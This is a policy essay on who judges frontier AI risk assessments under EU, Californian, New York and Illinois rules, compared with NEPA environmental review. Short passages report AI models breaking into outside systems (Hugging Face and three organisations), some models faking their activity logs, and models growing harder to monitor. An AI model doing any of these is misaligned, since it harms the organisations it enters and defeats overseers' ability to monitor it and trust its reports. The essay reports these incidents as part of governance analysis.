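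*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that Article 91 of the AI Act lets the office demand documents and information, including Model Reports. Article 92 lets it test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are insufficient or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk. The office can tell from documents whether an assessment is complete, but testing lets it check the company's method by running its own hacking tasks and seeing whether it also gets 38 percent.

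The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these tests. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including the source code, the weights and the ability to change the system's state while it runs. It can also make the company switch off any logging of the tests, because the company could otherwise read the regulator's questions and prepare its next model for them.

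Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $2 billion in yearly revenue could owe up to $60 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 applies the same 3 percent ceiling to those failures. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing.

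### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises the questions that Euractiv reported:

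- how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model;
- how they protect the buildings and machines that hold it;
- what access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor use of the model after release.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety or copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

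Most of the reported questions concern security and procedure. The question about evaluators' recommendations comes closest to a check on method, since a company that ignored its evaluators' criticism would struggle to defend its results.

The office then turned to the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) as reporting that the office sent both companies requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is an early example of the office judging a company's documents inadequate, although they concerned incidents and were not necessarily Model Reports.

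According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the office could open formal cases that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

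The companies may have a legal defence, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported wider doubts about how far the Commission's powers extend. The models were in testing when they broke out, and at least one was unreleased. If the Act does not cover internal use, the office could find a company's study of its test environment badly flawed and still have no breach to punish.

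The office also has few people to do this work. In July, Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has also appointed Professor Abate, who specialises in verifying and controlling AI-enabled systems, as lead scientific adviser to support its testing (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

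### Outside evaluators under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, as drafted by Samwald and colleagues, requires a signatory to have independent outside evaluators test its model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate security.

A company can skip outside tests for a risk if its model counts as about as safe as, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

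The exception for companies that search for an outside evaluator and find none is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce. But the company sets the pay, the timetable and much of the access, and poor terms will attract few applicants. The AI Office can check this to some extent, because the Model Report must explain why no outside evaluator took part. The company may also proceed despite an evaluator's doubts.

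### California's Attorney General

No California office approves a framework or a transparency report. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical safety incidents, but SB 53 does not require it to review the summaries on internal use.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law's penalties, by suing, according to the text reproduced by AGORA. The Attorney General can sue if a large developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. A company with $2 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than five hours, though penalties for several violations could add up.

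Small developers face no penalty for breaking their own, lighter duties, because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

The ban on false statements exempts statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. This exception could let a court judge a company's method. Suppose a company tests its model for only an hour and reports, in good faith, that the model cannot help attackers. If the claim turns out to be false, good faith would not be enough, and the court would have to decide whether an hour of testing made the claim reasonable. The Attorney General would first have to prove that the statement was false or misleading and that the error was material, which would often take evidence from inside the company.

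Employees could supply evidence that an assessment is inadequate. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General, with reasonable cause, that their employer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for the same concerns and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

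### The audit laws of 2026

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside review. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it examines, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending organisations for reasons such as conflicts of interest.

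No company has to hire one of these organisations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the system a voluntary framework. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, having had an audit is relevant but not conclusive. This gives companies a reason to buy an audit, but it could also lead them to choose a lenient auditor.

The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the news site CIO Dive. The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state to enact such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia. The two laws should make a credible auditor easier to find, but they do not require anyone to audit the documents that SB 53 makes companies publish.

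Illinois is the first state to require an audit, according to the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The yearly audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the auditor can also see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

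The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model on 50 hacking tasks. If it ran all 50, the auditor could find that it kept its promise, even if the tasks were far too easy. The public would get a summary and a redacted report, which is still more than California or New York guarantees.

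New York does not require an audit. Its Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can itself fine a company $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. That statement covers ownership and addresses, so these fines do not depend on the quality of an assessment. The office's power to write rules could matter more, for instance if it required companies to publish how they ran their tests.

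At the federal level, no one was required to rule on the reports companies sent under Executive Order 14110. The auditors under the White House Accord will report to a committee of each company's own board.

### How NEPA divides the judgement

A federal agency has to take responsibility for an environmental impact statement even when the project's sponsor drafts it, so someone outside the company judges its completeness and method before the project goes ahead. Under the 1978 regulations, the agency could answer a substantive comment by changing the analysis, correcting the facts or explaining why the comment did not justify a change.

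The Clean Air Act also requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to comment on other federal agencies' impact statements. From 1984 to 2018, the EPA gave each draft two grades, one for the project's environmental effects and one for the document itself, which could be adequate, short of information or inadequate. In 2010 it rated the State Department's draft on the Keystone XL oil pipeline inadequate, and the department published a supplementary draft the next year. No AI regulator publishes grades like these.

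Courts are the last to judge an assessment, and they defer to the agency. A judge can reject an impact statement if the agency ignored an important problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) shows how much courts defer. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon when opponents produced two new documents, a memo by state biologists and a federal soil survey, which suggested that the dam would harm fishing and water quality more than the Corps had predicted. The Corps had its own experts examine this evidence and decided not to write another supplement to its impact statement. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that decision, reasoning that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a court finds the other side more persuasive.

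On the same day, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, the Court held that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Judges therefore check whether the official had the necessary information and leave the conclusion to the official. In *Seven County* (2025), the Court told judges to be even more deferential.

Like NEPA, the AI laws leave an assessment's conclusion to whoever decides on the project. But under NEPA, an agency has to defend how it reached that conclusion against comments and a possible lawsuit by opponents, while a frontier developer's reasoning may never be read by a critic with the power to object.

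Courts also have more reason to defer to an agency than to a company. The Corps had no shareholders, and its experts had studied the evidence against the dam because the law required them to respond to it. A court that deferred to a developer's experts in the same way would be trusting people whose employer profits from the release.

### What outsiders can check

Under SB 53, a company may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York has similar rules. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the unredacted version in a lawsuit, but the public cannot check the company's explanation.

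Because SB 53 sets no minimum content for a summary, a reader cannot tell when a company has left out a failed test, whereas a redaction at least shows that something is missing.

Outsiders have less information in the EU, where companies have to publish summaries of their Model Reports only in some cases. If a company publishes no summary, outsiders cannot tell whether it reasonably judged that none was necessary or broke its commitment.

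The AI Office has opened three channels for complaints and reports, described in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. One covers certain AI systems that the office supervises directly, another is for businesses that build products on someone else's model, and the third takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer. If a business's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear from that business before dropping the case. An academic who finds a mistake in a published summary does not fit easily into any of the three channels, although they would probably have commented on a draft under NEPA.

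Researchers have instead graded companies on their own initiative. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern that process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52 percent.

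Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a figure, an outsider cannot check whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence. But a framework that scored 35 percent could still comply fully with SB 53, since the scoring criteria are much stricter than the law's ten topics.

Two other studies graded disclosure more broadly:

| Study | What it scored | Sample | Result |
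|---|---|---|---|
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford | 100 yes-or-no indicators on subjects such as data, computing power, risks and use | 13 companies | Average of 40 out of 100, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney |
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) | Public evidence that companies had kept the promises they made to President Biden | 16 companies | Average of 53 percent, with 83 percent for OpenAI |

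The index's average was 58 a year earlier, but the researchers added indicators in 2025, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. In the White House study, the average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent. That average is hard to interpret because a company that keeps its excellent security secret would get the same zero as a company with no security.

None of the three studies used the wording of SB 53 or the Code as its scale, and all three relied mainly on what companies disclose. The studies are good evidence about completeness and some evidence about method, but they cannot show whether a company was right to judge its model safe enough to release.

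### Self-assessment or outside review

Defenders of letting developers judge whether their own assessments are good enough can argue that developers know their models best, that their interest in a favourable result does little harm, that too few outsiders are qualified, and that outside review would take too long.

A company's engineers know how to get the best performance out of a new model, and an outsider with two weeks and limited access may underestimate what it can do. But much of that disadvantage comes from limited access, which regulators can fix, as the EU's rules on employee-level access show. Government weapons scientists can also judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would work in practice, which a company may have no lawful way to find out. Some errors take no expertise to find. Any careful second reader could have caught the contradiction between text and table in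 xAI's model card for Grok 4.20.

A developer that assesses its own model has a conflict of interest, even if everyone at the company is honest. A developer that has spent $1 billion on training makes many small choices about which tests to run and when to stop, and each choice can make release more likely.

An outside assessor still has a conflict of interest if the company picks and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were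 about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

A few well-known nonprofits that evaluate AI have more reputation to lose than factory inspectors do. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the attackers, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reposted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR and Redwood Research still reported that some of OpenAI's models had faked their activity logs. But a commercial auditor that needs next year's contract will be in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat. The Code, SB 813 and the Illinois act all let the company choose its reviewer. The EU's rules for testing under Article 92 are better on this point because the Commission appoints the experts.

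The strongest argument for self-assessment is that outside assessors have limited capacity. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit as small and the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller. Requiring strict independence shrinks that pool further. The Commission has to take into account whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the people with the most experience of testing frontier models usually got it by working with developers.

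The shortage limits how many models outsiders can examine, but they could still examine some. If 36 people each work 220 days a year and spend a quarter of that time on testing, they have 1,980 days for it. A team of four that spends 20 days on each model could then examine about 25 models a year. Those assumptions are generous, because the same staff also handle information requests and incidents. Even so, the office could probably test the few models each year that reach a new risk tier and rely on documents for the rest. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask the EU to build this kind of capacity. They argue that the most demanding duties now depend on companies' own declarations and that officials should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

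The objection that review would delay releases is weaker. The model in the 2027 calendar exists for about three months before its release on June 1, so reviewers who need 20 business days could start as late as May 3 and finish in time. Delay would be harder to avoid for small updates, which some companies release every few weeks, but the Code's exemption for similarly safe models already covers many of those.

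Different judges therefore suit different parts of an assessment. Checking completeness takes little work, and a regulator could do it for every report within days of receiving it. Evaluators chosen by the regulator and paid by companies through a common fund could check the method for the most capable models before release. The company could still draw the conclusion, much as the agency does under NEPA, if it had to answer the evaluators' objections in writing. If the evaluators objected that the company's testers had stopped after an hour, the company would have to run the tests for longer or explain to the regulator why an hour was enough.

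## Whether an assessment can change a release decision

Even if independent evaluators confirm a developer's finding that its model could do serious harm, the developer may want to release the model. Whether the finding makes any difference depends on the consequences the law attaches to it. NEPA attaches very few, since an official may still approve a project after its assessment finds serious harm.

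### A ski resort and a herd of deer

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) shows how far that freedom goes. In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service wrote an EIS of almost 150 pages, which compared five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts serving 10,500 skiers at a time. The state's Department of Game commented that the local herd of more than 30,000 mule deer could shrink by over half. The Forest Service estimated a loss of about 15 percent, mainly from construction that the resort would attract nearby. The agency summarised both views in the EIS, recommended the second-largest resort, and approved a permit in 1984.

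An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a detailed plan to limit the damage before approving skiing there. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the agency could have approved it "notwithstanding the loss of 15 percent, 50 percent, or even 100 percent" of the herd, provided it had followed the procedure. An environmental impact statement must discuss ways to limit harm, but the agency need not adopt any of them.

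Stevens still thought the procedure was "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". An agency that has to look for harm is less likely to discover it only after spending the money. The assessment also gives critics a document to respond to and other authorities time to act. At Sandy Butte, for instance, the county could restrict wood stoves and keep houses off the deer's winter range.

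He also pointed out that other statutes can forbid what NEPA permits. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a protected species. If an EIS reveals that a dam would wipe out a protected fish, that law can stop the dam. American law has no equivalent for AI assessments, because no federal statute bars a company from releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous.

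### How often an impact statement changes a project

Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) later tested Stevens's prediction in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*. They examined 108 EIS processes spanning 22 years, recording what agencies changed and whether the agencies gave public comments as the reason.

| What the agency changed | Statements with the change | Agency credited public comments |
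|---|---|---|
| The alternatives it studied | 78 of 108 | 69 |
| Its plan for limiting harm | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| Its preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

Overall, the paper concluded that comments altered decisions in 62 percent of cases. The abstract says 11 percent of cases had a new preferred alternative, but the reported count of 21 in 104 cases is 20 percent. On either figure, agencies usually kept their first choice and adjusted it.

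The study relied on the agencies' own explanations, and an agency that has to answer public comments has a reason to credit those comments. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, instead compared the initial proposals for oil and gas fields in four western states with the final decisions, and found that the final versions did substantially less environmental damage. Most of the reduction came between the draft and the final statement, and little came afterwards. Statements that considered more alternatives produced larger reductions.

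Other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, and changes in technology and the economy explained some of the improvement but not all of it. However, a company that expects to bargain may propose more drilling than it wants, which would make the final version look like a concession. Controversial projects may also attract more alternatives and more pressure to cut back, so the alternatives may not cause the larger reductions.

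In a second study, *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, Ruple and Capone looked at 16 EISs on plans for managing federal land. The revised plans applied significantly more protective rules, with no statistically significant change in jobs or in the pace of oil and gas development. Many of the changes an EIS brings about may therefore be cheap ones that nobody had looked for. Rushed drafts were more likely to need a supplementary statement, which took far more time than the rush had saved.

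Lawsuits do not seem to be the main reason for these changes. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2019) reviewed 1,499 court opinions from 13 years and found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions was litigated. That figure understates the pressure on large projects, because most NEPA decisions are routine and uncontested. An agency may also improve a statement because it fears a lawsuit that never comes.

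The requirement to assess impacts also changes who works at an agency. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) gives the example of an agency that must study how its projects affect fish. The agency has to hire fisheries scientists, who probably care more about fish than the engineers do and who then take part in internal debates. Research on the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service found this effect. AI developers already employ safety researchers, but the state laws do not require a company to hire any or to give them a say in a release.

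### Four ways a duty to write can change conduct

A law that only makes a company write something can influence its decisions in four ways:

1. *A binding rule.* The law makes the decision depend on the result, so that a company may not release a model if the assessment comes out badly.
2. *An enforceable promise.* The company announces what it will do if it finds a danger, and the law makes it keep its word.
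3. *Publicity.* Customers, journalists, employees and officials read the assessment and put pressure on the company.
4. *Fear of liability.* If the model later causes harm, the assessment is evidence of what the company knew, so the company has a reason to deal with the danger first.

NEPA depends mostly on publicity, along with lawsuits over procedure. The AI laws use all four, in different mixtures.

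### Rules that tie the release to the result

The EU's Code of Practice contains the only binding rule now in operation that makes release depend on the result of a risk assessment. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, use or sell a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. It also may not proceed if it expects a risk to become unacceptable soon.

Measure 4.2 is stricter than NEPA. Under a similar rule, the Forest Service could not have found the loss of the deer unacceptable and still approved the resort. But it could have declared in advance that losing half the herd was acceptable. Developers have the same freedom, because each writes its own test of acceptable risk in its safety framework.

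Suppose the imaginary company's filters stop 95 percent of requests for attack code. The company may release the model if its framework requires 90 percent, but not if it requires 99 percent, even though the evidence is the same. The rule therefore works best against a company that set a demanding limit long before release and would now like to ignore it. The Code also requires the company to justify its limits, so the AI Office can challenge its reasons.

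Measure 4.2 binds only companies that signed the Code, but the Commission can act against any developer under Article 93 of the AI Act, a power its spokesman stressed in September 2026. It can request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request that a developer reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A company that ignores a request can be fined.

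Under Article 93, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission decides whether the offer is good enough and can make it legally binding.

Article 93 gives the strongest power over releases in any of these laws, but it usually applies after a release, which is too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

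Legislatures in two American states have passed binding bans on unreasonably risky releases, but neither ban survived. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A March 2026 amendment deleted the ban on deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Cooley. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the ban will never apply to anyone.

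Unlike Measure 4.2, New York's ban would have depended on how risky the model was rather than on how the company had rated it. A company that sincerely judged its model safe could still have broken the law if a court found the risk unreasonable. The company's assessment would have served as evidence for one side or the other.

### Promises a company makes to itself

California relies mainly on developers' enforceable promises. Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the framework promises not to release a model above a certain level of risk, that promise is binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains such a promise, so California could in principle sue OpenAI for releasing a model that was unsafe by the company's own test.

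But a company can change the promises in its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose a framework requires outside testing before every release. On June 1 the company deletes that requirement and releases a model that no outsider has tested. It publishes the new framework and its reasons on June 30, four weeks after the model went on sale.

The law does not specify which version of the framework binds the company during those four weeks. The Attorney General could argue that the published version applies, because the duty to comply and the duty to publish are in the same sentence. The company could reply that the law plainly allows it to publish a change later. No official has to approve the company's justification for a change, so "our competitors do not do this" would probably be enough if it were true.

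OpenAI and Anthropic each have both a framework written for legal compliance and an older safety policy. If only the compliance framework is legally binding, a company could keep its most ambitious promises in the other document. SB 53 broadly defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the older policies also seem to fit that definition. No court has ruled on the question.

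**The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint.** The first public dispute over this duty began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level might facilitate significant cyberattacks, especially if someone automated them or used the model at scale.

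The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating triggered OpenAI's promise in the framework that models with high cybersecurity risk would have safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. It said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests.

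Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release if the rule was unclear.

The Attorney General's office did not rule on who was right. It told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

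The Midas Project has the better argument on procedure, because a company is not really bound by a promise if it can find an ambiguity when the promise becomes inconvenient and settle it in its own favour. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow the framework. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, good faith would therefore not excuse OpenAI, though it might reduce the penalty.

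However, OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework a day earlier and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said this made the alleged violation "especially embarrassing", because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. A company that neglects to update its framework is therefore easier to catch than one that deliberately weakens it before a risky release.

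### Publicity and the fear of lawsuits

In the Codex dispute, an outside group compared OpenAI's safety report with its framework within days of the release and found an apparent gap. It could do this only because OpenAI had published both documents. The group complained after customers already had the model, but publicity can still affect how a company restricts a model it hosts and how it prepares the next one.

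In the EU, publicity is a weaker influence because the public rarely has a right to see a Model Report. NEPA is stronger in this respect because it lets outsiders read the analysis while the agency is still deciding, which none of the AI laws does. The oil and gas study found that most of the improvement came during that period, between the draft and the final statement.

Liability was a larger part of California's earlier plans. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53 and that the law traded away liability provisions. Still, the act's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies, so someone harmed by a model can sue for negligence and use the developer's published assessment as evidence. The act's findings also state that safety will depend partly on developers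 taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That statement creates no duty, but a plaintiff's lawyer would quote it.

Safety warnings can become evidence in a lawsuit. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in state court, alleging that the company had launched ChatGPT through deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier accused them of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings" and putting children at great risk. The claims do not depend on a frontier AI law. If they succeed, other developers will learn that ignoring a written warning is expensive.

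A company could wrongly conclude that it should write fewer warnings. SB 53 does little to prevent this, because a large developer must publish the results of the assessments it commits to in its framework, but it can commit to few.

For a large company, fear of lawsuits may matter more than fear of a fine. A company with $2 billion in yearly revenue whose new model should raise sales by 10 percent would lose about $17 million in sales by delaying the release a month. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not justify the wait, even if the company were certain to pay it. But if an extra month of testing cut the chance of a $2.5 billion court judgment by one percentage point, waiting would save $25 million on average.

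The same logic fails for the largest disasters. A company of that size could not pay for $500 billion in damage, so any loss beyond its assets gives it no further reason to be careful. Victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to the harm, which could be difficult if the attacker had used several tools. Fear of liability therefore works better against harms such as a user's suicide than against the catastrophes that SB 53 covers.

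### Releases that companies delayed or restricted

If assessments change decisions, some releases should have been late, limited or cancelled. There are several well-known cases from 2025 and 2026:

| Date | What the company did | Stated cause | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with weapons | It could not rule out that the model had reached a risk threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy |
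| July 2025 | OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years | Altman wanted more safety tests, since nobody can take back published weights | Company decision |
| January 2026 | xAI blocked some sexualised images of real people | Part of the block applied only where such images are illegal | Partly law |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners | The model's hacking ability | Company decision |
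| 2026 | OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking functions | The model had reached "Critical" in the company's framework | Company policy |
| November 2026 | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse needed to improve | Company decision |

A frontier AI law was not the stated cause in any of these cases. The xAI case comes closest to having a legal cause, but the laws involved were about sexual images. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was still investigating xAI after the company had added its restrictions. "Just because you stop going forward doesn't mean you get a pass," Bonta said.

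Anthropic's pause is the most sweeping of the six. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced it on November 30 in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", along with a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. He said no incident had prompted the training delay. The pause is a company statement and does not appear to change Anthropic's framework, so the company could probably end it early without breaking SB 53. If Anthropic had announced a pause and then secretly carried on, the ban on misleading statements might apply.

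The table is only weak evidence that the laws have no effect. The EU could not enforce its rules until August 2026, and SB 53 was less than a year old at the time of Anthropic's pause. Companies also prefer to present caution as their own idea. Some of the policies in the table now have legal force, so a company that cites its policy may also be considering the risk of enforcement by the Attorney General. A company that quietly cancels a release after a bad test result leaves no public trace.

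But the cases show that assessment can change a release without a law. In at least two of them, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the company measured an ability, compared the result with a threshold it had set earlier, and restricted the model as a result. Measure 4.2 requires this same sequence. A law would add most when a company measures a dangerous ability and would rather not act on it.

### Is disclosure enough?

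*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, defends the approach of California, New York and Illinois. Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. On this view, detailed safety requirements passed in 2024 would have been designed for models that nobody uses any more. A law that holds each company to its own published commitments stays current because companies revise those commitments as the models change.

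*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that companies report serious incidents.

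Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, opposes copying SB 53 into federal law. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, it argues that the act does not require companies to reduce catastrophic risks, even those they have found in models already in use. It adds that the act sets no minimum standard for a company's commitments and that no one systematically checks whether the company keeps them. ARI says the original RAISE Act, which still banned unreasonable risk, would have given the public recourse against a reckless company. It also quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

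ARI slightly overstates its case when it claims that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, and a document without any protocols would not qualify. Weak protocols would qualify, however, so the practical difference is small.

California cannot stop a company from releasing a model if the company honestly describes a serious danger and follows its own framework, even if that framework is weak. After a disaster, victims can sue under ordinary law, and the Attorney General can punish broken promises or false statements. The original RAISE Act would have let New York go to court over the release itself.

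Bailey's argument about speed is persuasive against detailed rules, because a limit based on a particular hacking test would soon be obsolete. It is much less persuasive against a ban on unreasonable risk, which specifies no test or score. Courts have applied reasonable care to cars, medicines and factories without a new statute for each invention, and the standard rises as better safeguards become available.

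The better objection to such a ban is its vagueness. Judges have little experience with these models, and a developer could not be sure before a release whether a court would later call the risk unreasonable. A cautious company might therefore withhold a useful model, while a careless one might release its model anyway. ARI's other proposal would reduce that uncertainty by letting federal agencies set minimum standards, drawing on the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. It would also give the agencies emergency powers for imminent dangers.

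Events in 2026 have moved some opinion towards stricter rules. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and the narrower SB 53, called it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

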